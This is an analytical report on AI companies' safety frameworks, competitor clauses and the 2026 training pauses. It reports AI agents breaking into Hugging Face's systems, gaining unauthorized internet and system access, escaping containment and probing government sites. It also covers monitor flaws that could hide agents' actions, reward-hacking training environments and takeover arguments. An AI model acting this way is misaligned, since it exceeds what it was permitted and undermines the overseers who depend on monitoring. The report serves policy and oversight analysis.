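Mowshowitz agrees with supporters of handover about much of the problem but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks every alternative he has seen is either worse than handover or too unstable to last. The only way he knows to avoid handover without choosing something at least as "doomed or cursed" is not to build superintelligent AI. He believes most AI companies know handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer.

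One alternative he examines comes from Boaz Barak, who wants people to keep control by using aligned AI to monitor other AI. The aligned systems would have to stay ahead of the misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak expects this to fail on the present path, because it would require a cap on the rate of progress and he doesn't know a good way to set or impose one. Since his plan depends on such a cap, it supports the case for shared limits more than it offers an alternative to them.

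The Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Under the second condition, even a safe superintelligence would have to wait if people did not want it. Amodei's appeal to legitimate democratic processes implies something similar, but his company has not made its work depend on public support.

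Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a harsher case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train an AI until it performs well rather than designing its goals line by line, so it may end up with goals they neither chose nor noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with such goals would use the world's resources to pursue them and kill everyone in the process, even if it did not hate people. They therefore want an international halt to AI development. If they are right, planning to hand authority to a benevolent AI is no safer than trying to control AI, because nobody knows how to make a benevolent one.

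Competition also threatens a ban. A government that believed Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to break it, but one that put the danger at 5% might. A ban among governments that disagree about the danger therefore needs inspections and penalties.

A ban would also leave part of the original problem in place. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies even without superintelligence or a sudden jump in ability, as long as AI is cheaper than people and good enough for most jobs. Competing employers would adopt such AI even if nobody ever built anything smarter.

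## Whether written safety commitments weaken under competition

A developer that expects competition to tempt it later can promise in advance how it will behave. Safety frameworks are the industry's main attempt to do this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best one to study because it is the oldest and began with a promise to pause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed Anthropic "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic replaced it nine months later.

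### What Anthropic rewrote

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement whatever other companies do separately from those it thinks every frontier developer should implement. Anthropic wrote of the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The two lists differ most at the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own plans include ambitious security research, keeping and analyzing logs of all critical development work, and systematic checks of Claude's behavior. For the industry, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its models will not lead to catastrophe. The argument should cover theft by a top-tier state, misuse by any insider up to and including the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals of their own. Because Anthropic's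 own list mostly describes work to do rather than a result to achieve, the company could finish everything on it and still be unable to make the argument it recommends for the industry.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The one that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

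Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", but looked likely enough to prepare for. So by its own account, it gave up the promise before it had faced a choice between pausing and falling behind, because it expected to face one.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

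Anthropic is in the lead if it has such a model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It must then delay development and deployment until it has made a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes it company policy to use a lead to improve safety.

A different duty applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

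In the remaining situation, a competitor has a single safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's. Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but only if it could do so at a cost similar to or lower than the competitor's. It does not promise to delay. This commitment can apply even without a highly capable model.

Nearly all of this depends on Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic does not define "soon", "clear evidence" or "significant lead", and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The definition of "soon" matters because the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one in December 2026. Anthropic may never be in the lead if three months counts as "soon", but it could be in the lead with a rival close behind if it doesn't.

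The condition is also hard to meet because it covers "every" competitor. If even one lacks strong safety measures, Anthropic is released from its promise to match the rest. Suppose each competitor has a 90% chance of having such measures, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is 73% with three competitors and 59% with five.

That leaves out the most dangerous situation in the race models, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic has no duty to delay, but it says it remains free to pause and "would strongly consider" doing so. If it thinks the whole industry is imposing a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must explain in its next public risk report how it compares with its competitors and what benefits justify continuing. If that comparison plays a major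 role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

The appendix suits the assurance game described earlier. Anthropic will be careful if it is confident that the others will be. But if every developer adopted the same appendix and none could prove its own care, each could keep developing AI while it waited for evidence that the others were being careful. One developer would have to publish a convincing safety argument first. Anthropic says it intends to do so and that such public demonstrations could help avoid a race to the bottom.

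### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its IPO filing that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. The company based this judgment on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), not on what it had observed from current models.

Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the company comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that continuing the trend seems likely to speed progress up further.

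Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two normal years' worth of progress in one year. Suppose a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, for a combined gain of 9 times. Two such years bring a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), so a year at double pace would have to bring 81 times, not 18 (twice 9). Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

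The November determination was about Anthropic's pace and models still to come. The announcement does not mean that the company already has a "highly capable" model, which is the policy's term for one that crosses the threshold. One day earlier, in the report published with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

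The distinction affects what Anthropic now has to do. Its own plans for this threshold clearly apply, but some of that work was already well under way. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security projects by April. It had also promised to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to do this. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met that goal on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system's results with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

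Anthropic's duty to report may matter more. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the last one came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. The report must cover whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard it recommends for the industry. Anthropic could therefore have to admit publicly that it doesn't meet that standard.

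An external review is required if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that outsiders need to judge its conclusions. Read literally, the rule might not apply to a report that covers no such model. But Anthropic separately promises an external review in its plans for this threshold, so skipping one would be hard to justify.

The promises to delay probably don't apply. Anthropic can count as being in the lead if it "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, and expecting to reach a threshold might satisfy that condition. But it would also need clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI's best model ties with Anthropic's on one major index. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have strong evidence that every serious competitor can contain catastrophic risk. Meeting the threshold mainly requires Anthropic to do more safety work and explain more of its reasoning,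 and doesn't require it to stop.

Under the older policy, Anthropic would normally have had to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. A company can more easily announce that it has crossed a threshold when it doesn't then have to stop. So although the November announcement is good evidence that Anthropic takes the threshold seriously, it is weak evidence that the company would accept a large loss because of it.

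Outsiders also have little basis for checking the determination. Zinner notes that the filing did not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw much more, but Anthropic stopped it from publishing some of the forecasts.

It is hard to judge even whether a developer has already crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward the view that Anthropic had not crossed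 the threshold by that date.

Anthropic had changed the definition only a week before that date. In version 3.0, a model would have met the threshold if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. From July, Anthropic compared progress with the fastest extended pace it had seen without significant help from AI. It also excluded cases in which progress was much faster than it would have been without AI, but the overall pace was steady or slowing. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress might simply continue.

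The distinction is reasonable, but it also made the threshold harder to cross. In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or any other leading lab would change the threshold. He still takes such documents seriously, but no longer literally. Anthropic's announcement three months later counts somewhat against his prediction, because the company said it had met the definition and did not change it.

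### What other developers promised

Competitor clauses are older than version 3.0. In October 2024 Anthropic said in a footnote to its policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. In February 2025 Google DeepMind presented some of the measures in its Frontier Safety Framework as recommendations for the industry, and warned that it might adopt them only if others did. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

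OpenAI's last condition stops it from lowering its safeguards all the way to the level of the least careful developer, but that level still determines how far it can lower them. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, and two careful developers with this clause are at 80. If a third releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 20, both might be able to drop to just above 20. The condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully could stop them, but it becomes easier to satisfy once the third model has already made the world more dangerous.

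Meta's 2025 framework had a less obvious exception. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it could not reduce the risk. That promise would not apply if a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario. Microsoft promised that year to pause if it could not sufficiently reduce a risk, and let its executives weigh a model's benefits against the remaining risk. xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, instead set numerical limits on test results, such as requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests on restricted subjects.

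Companies often revise these documents, so the dates in the table matter.

| Framework | What the developer promised | What releases it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | To delay if it clearly leads, or if all relevant rivals have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them | A close rival, or doubt about whether every rival is careful | Chief executive and a designated safety officer; the board and Trust must also approve some risk reports |
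| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adequate safeguards before releasing models at its "high" level, and during development at "critical" | A rival's release of a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Stronger security and deployment safeguards at critical levels of capability | Failure of other developers to adopt similar measures | Internal governance bodies |
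| Meta, February 2025 | To stop development, or withhold release, at its highest risk levels | A finding that the model adds too little to what existing technology allows | Senior managers |
| xAI, August 2025 | To keep models within numerical limits on chosen tests | The limits themselves do not depend on rivals | The company |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | To pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk | A finding that safeguards are adequate and benefits outweigh the remaining risk | Executives or their delegates |

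OpenAI's clause allows it to do less if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's requires it to do more if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's version gives other developers a better reason to improve, because one that demonstrates strong safety can oblige Anthropic to match it. But Anthropic's version is weaker to begin with, because Anthropic no longer makes a firm promise about what it will do in a close race.

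A numerical limit like xAI's avoids both problems because it doesn't change when a competitor behaves badly. But it is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. A model could refuse restricted requests on the test and still answer them when a user phrases them in a way the test didn't cover.

### How independent raters scored the frameworks

Independent raters gave all the frameworks low marks in 2025. In July the nonprofit SaferAI scored companies on how well they identify, analyze, treat and govern risks. Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

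*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, scored 12 frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. The companies generally did not specify a capability level at which they would pause development, which is the commitment that competition would probably make hardest to keep.

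In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 AI Safety Index, eight experts graded companies on 35 indicators, including their safety research and the harms their current models cause, as well as their written safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that exceeds human abilities.

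The leading companies scored highest in both comparisons. That fits the theory that developers neglect safety when they fall behind, but leading companies may also score higher because they have larger safety teams or more experience writing such documents. A single year's scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Scoring the same company before and after a revision would be more useful. SaferAI did this when Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024. It lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, mainly because Anthropic had replaced some precise commitments with more general ones. The 2025 scores came too early to measure the effect of version 3.0 of the policy.

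### Whether competition caused the change

Anthropic had other reasons to rewrite its policy, including that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like".

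Some of the old rules were also too rigid. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed one round of tests three days late because staff were improving the methods. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. It had also promised to test whether models were a set distance below a dangerous level, but nobody knew how to measure that distance reliably. A company with no competitors could plausibly change its rules for the same reasons.

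Unreliable tests and the need for flexibility don't explain why Anthropic now promises to delay only in situations that depend on its rivals. If tests are unreliable, a cautious company can treat a doubtful case as a dangerous one. Anthropic did something like that in 2025, when it committed to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It could also have made its rule more flexible without ending the promise, by requiring itself to delay until it had a strong argument for safety, with no fixed list of safeguards.

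The policy still requires the developer to delay if it is in the lead with no close competitor, but not if a competitor is close behind. The developer's tests would be just as immature and its judgment just as fallible in either case, so competition best explains why it dropped the broader promise. Poor tests and rigid rules better explain the many changes to thresholds and procedures.

A skeptic could reply that Anthropic simply wanted more freedom and used competition as a respectable excuse. The appendix is consistent with that too, because a promise to be careful when far ahead restricts a company little if it is rarely far ahead. The real test would be whether Anthropic delayed when it had a clear lead and a lot of money at stake. However, Anthropic has accepted some delay that the policy probably does not require, which counts against the skeptic. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic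 announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend the current delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January.

The lack of regulation is more a part of the same explanation than an alternative to it. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must make an argument for safety and whether that argument is good enough. If those third parties could stop every developer without a good enough argument, a company could keep a strict promise without losing its place to a careless rival. Some laws now require safety frameworks, but a law that makes a company publish its promises can still let it choose weak ones.

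An earlier revision shows how hard it can be to identify a motive. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its next level of security had to withstand. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 and activated that level for the first time. Anthropic argued that the relevant dangers did not require protection against these insiders, because few employees could steal a model and the main worry was misuse by many ordinary users. That may be right, but the company relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it, and no outsider could tell whether it would have made the same change with more time.

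### A broken promise or a more honest one

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, charges that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For example, a researcher choosing an employer might have relied on the promise to pause, as might a lawmaker deciding whether to make pausing a legal duty. Once Anthropic changed the policy, neither could recover what they had given up by relying on it.

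Anthropic says it always intended the policy to be a "living document". It did publish and explain its revisions, which is better than quietly ignoring a rule. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, and the board can approve it after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect but doesn't have to give advance notice, so employees and regulators may learn of a change too late to respond.

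The change can be defended on the grounds that keeping the promise might have made things worse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a shared one, but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. The strength of this defense depends on how rivals and governments would respond.

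Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% if a careful developer reaches very powerful AI first and 20% if a careless one does. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 12.5%. If the careful developer pauses and the careless one continues, the chance rises to 20%. But suppose the pause might also persuade the rest of the industry to slow down, which would reduce the chance to 2%. If r is the probability of that, the chance of disaster after a pause is 20(1 − r) + 2r, or 20 − 18r, percent. In this example, pausing lowers the overall risk only if r is above about 42%.

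These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Someone who thinks a pause by a leading developer would shock governments into acting should want Anthropic to keep its promise, unless they also expect customers to switch to OpenAI within a week. Nobody has much evidence about r, because no leading developer has paused long enough to test it.

The defense also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would replace it, and that its leading position doesn't make the race much faster. Amodei concedes some acceleration, writing that a leading company can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's progress makes its rivals hurry, the risk without a pause is higher than in the example, and pausing alone is easier to justify.

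A pause would not necessarily end the company's safety research either. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, before the stock sale. That could have funded research on its existing models for some time, though the company also owed far more than that in future payments for computing power. After a long pause, those models would no longer be the most capable or the most dangerous. So the claim that a company loses its ability to do safety research if it pauses is plausible for a long pause, but much less so for one of a few months.

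Anthropic replaced the old promise with more disclosure. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts to make the whole case for safety in one place, where readers can challenge each step. The report makes eight claims about high-stakes misbehavior by Anthropic's models, including that the expected harm from known faults is low. It also lists ways the analysis could be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. One section contains Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch some errors but is not an independent check.

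Disclosure has already enabled outside criticism. METR could dispute Anthropic's public account of its acceleration because it had read the private version of the report. Under the policy, external reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they write a public report in which they can criticize the company's conclusions and omissions. Since April, the Trust has been able to demand such a review and has had to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also promises that about once a year an outsider will check whether it has followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

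Revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. The Trust's new power was an improvement. In May, Anthropic lowered the scale of harm that its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covers, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it. But it also narrowed the threshold to models that can substitute for scarce human experts, and Mowshowitz worries that this neglects other ways a model could help. In July, Anthropic stopped requiring that nearly all its staff receive unredacted risk reports. At least 200 employees must still get them, and the rest get a version with few redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but fewer employees can now see all the evidence and object to what the public version omits.

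For a developer that can no longer promise to stop even if its rivals continue, these measures are a limited substitute. They make a dangerous decision harder to hide and somewhat harder to make without a good argument, but they don't let an outsider reverse it. Even when Anthropic relies on its rivals' behavior to justify a serious risk, the strongest additional check is approval by its own board and the Trust, and the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

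## What developers did when safety and speed conflicted

In 2026 both leading developers paused training because of how their own models had behaved. OpenAI paused after the July attack on Hugging Face and again in September, and Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks in the summer. No government ordered these pauses, so they are better evidence than a written policy of what a developer will do when caution takes time.

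### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had reason to halt its tests well before its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and reaching the internet, though it should have been able to do neither. On July 4 the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The leaders who handled this second warning did not know about the messages. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests within days.

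By July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and told the public a day later.

In early July, OpenAI staff repaired what looked like an ordinary security fault and went back to work. Restarting was the default, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone weighed the danger and chose speed. Spending a week finding out why the agents had been so active might have prevented the attack and the much longer stop that followed. OpenAI later conceded that it should have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

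### OpenAI's first pause

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let projects restart one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on August 28.

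Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued during the pause. She adds that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

The attack was only one of the reasons. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack skills in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its framework requires at that level. Some training and testing of Astra continued in more secure environments, while many other projects had to wait. On September 1, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level and that the company's safeguards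 were now good enough for release.

This is the year's best example of a written threshold slowing a valuable model. But OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were adequate and was rewriting the framework at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

OpenAI seems to have used the time well. It built a test based on the July attack, giving models very hard tasks and the opportunity to try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of trials, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a test based on a past attack is best at catching the behavior that caused that attack.

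### Anthropic's pause

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them involving Claude Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI had deliberately turned off the developers' cyber safeguards and given the models internet access, and it found no real-world harm.

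On August 14 Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI announced its pause four days later, and Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

But Anthropic had slowed down too. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents. That pause was probably in force on August 14. The two statements are compatible because the pause covered certain kinds of training, not whole models. Outsiders, however, could not have known in mid-August that both leaders were holding back.

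Anthropic also stopped outside companies' cyberattack tests on its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. By August 31, both kinds of test were running again, along with most of the reinforcement learning. Some high-risk training tasks were still paused pending human review or better monitoring.

An earlier stop is more revealing because no public incident came before it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices, faster than it could check them, and some of the environments rewarded cheating. In April the company froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

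Anthropic gave up product work for safety and security when OpenAI had not yet paused anything. It also had selfish reasons to do so, because faulty training tasks can make a model worse at its job and Anthropic thought its exposure to attackers was growing faster than its defenses. A company with no interest in anyone else's safety might have made some of the same changes. The freeze applied to changes in the training tasks, and Anthropic did not say that training itself stopped.

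### OpenAI's second pause

On September 20, another of OpenAI's internal research models got limited internet access from an environment that should have had none. The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff took about two and a half more hours to halt the run by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*.

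A month earlier, OpenAI had told its staff to pause any run that triggered the most serious kind of alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was that serious, they missed the deadline by about two hours. Unlike in July, when OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing, in September it noticed almost at once but was slow to use its power to stop them. That delay is a different weakness in human authority, and probably easier to fix.

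OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had also acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. This pause was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and any use of tools by the most capable models. The company decided to start a new training run rather than continue training the model involved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

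While training was paused, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed training on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on October 23, when OpenAI announced it. By then the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and regulators in Europe were asking questions.

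| | OpenAI, July–August | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; some research use of models | Higher-risk reinforcement learning; outside cyberattack tests, and briefly in-house ones | Training and testing of the most capable models, and use of them with tools |
| When it resumed | After two weeks for most of the training; August 28 for the largest run | After several weeks; some tasks were still off on August 31 | October 1 |
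| Known cost | "Great cost and delays", with no total | No figure | No figure; OpenAI abandoned one training run |
| When the company announced the pause | August 18 | August 31 | September 25 |

### What caution costs

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing power that models use when they run rather than in training. The share varies a lot by type of work.

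If computing power were the only limit, a 20% monitoring overhead would stretch 10 weeks of fully monitored work to 12, or to 11 if monitored inference made up only half of the work. Two evenly matched developers would notice the difference within months. A developer with a lead could bear it for longer. Even if the leader monitored everything and its pursuer monitored nothing, the overhead would take about a year and a half to use up a three-month lead, all else being equal.

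The direct cost of investigating the July attack was small for a company of OpenAI's size. Experts told Forlini that the computing alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is only a little over three hours of the company's revenue that quarter. The delay to the largest training run probably cost more. If OpenAI paused that run as soon as it traced the attack to its agents, the delay lasted 39 days.

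Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. It had already lost its head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety. Researchers are scarce, so a pause that persuades some of them to stay may make up for part of the time it loses.

### Models held back from release

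Developers have also withheld finished models from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead it gave access to a group of technology and security companies, called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws first. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* notes that skeptics could call this a publicity stunt, but that AISI's tests supported Anthropic's warning.

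In June Anthropic released Fable, a version of its next model with safeguards, but withheld Mythos 5, the version without them, from the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Fable might be nearly as dangerous as Mythos 5 if users could easily get around the safeguards.

OpenAI did something similar with Astra, at first limiting access to its most advanced cyberattack skills to a small group of testers. On September 28 it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The delay left OpenAI without a new top model to show at its annual conference for software developers the next day. AI executives were also due at the White House that day, and a cautious decision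 may have been more welcome there than a risky release.

These decisions cost the companies some sales, but both kept competing. Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a safeguarded successor in about two months. By early December OpenAI had released a later version of its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company may also keep using a model internally that the public can't buy, including to help build the next one. Holding back a release protects people from misuse by customers, but it does much less to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

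### Signs of haste

Complaints about rushed testing predate the incidents of 2026. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of its cautious release of GPT-2 in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought OpenAI was moving toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with months previously. Google published its safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people could first use the model.

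In a comparable case, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, 2026, the day after it described its own pause, without first letting AISI test the model. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organizations got access. Anthropic gave no public reason, and British officials suspected that American AI companies were falling into line with the Trump administration.

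If that is right, the cause was politics rather than haste, but the effect on oversight was bad either way. The institute had published an unflattering report on the previous Mythos model only weeks earlier, and a developer that can choose its testers can leave out one that has just embarrassed it.

The companies' own accounts contain better evidence of haste. Anthropic admits that in some cases its reviewers dismissed automated warnings about training tasks as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use longer than they should have been. It generally checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only after the tests. OpenAI had good monitors before July but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. Both companies had built safeguards but did not extend them as their work grew. A race would encourage this kind of neglect because people can fall into it without deciding to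 be reckless, just by starting new work a little faster than they extend the checks.

On October 22 METR and another outside research group, Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. The review took place earlier in the year, so it does not measure how well the present system works. According to Reuters, OpenAI told the groups that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The finding matters because OpenAI relies on monitoring to decide when to pause.

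### Whether a developer would stop alone

OpenAI stopped training twice in one quarter and was still level with Anthropic at the end of the year. This shows that a leading developer can stop important training for weeks and remain a leader, which counts against the claim that competition makes even a short stop impossible.

The two summer pauses are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would accept a long stop that lets a rival get ahead. Both followed incidents that had become public, when carrying on as before might have frightened customers and lawmakers more than a delay would. They also overlapped, so neither leader lost much ground to the other. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that both companies were preparing for share offerings that could value them at a trillion dollars or more. Investors want growth, but they also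 don't want another attack just before they buy, so a pause in those months could have been good for business.

OpenAI's September pause comes closer to a developer stopping alone, since Anthropic announced no matching stop, but it ended six days after OpenAI announced it. Anthropic's April freeze and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are also encouraging, because internal concerns prompted them rather than an attack discovered by outsiders. Each was limited, though, and the companies kept developing other models. The later delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model is a bigger sacrifice, but still a short delay.

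Freedman expects the length of future pauses to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their models are aligned. The harder it is to tell whether a model is safe, the longer a careful company has to wait, and the more customers it may lose to a competitor that accepts less evidence.

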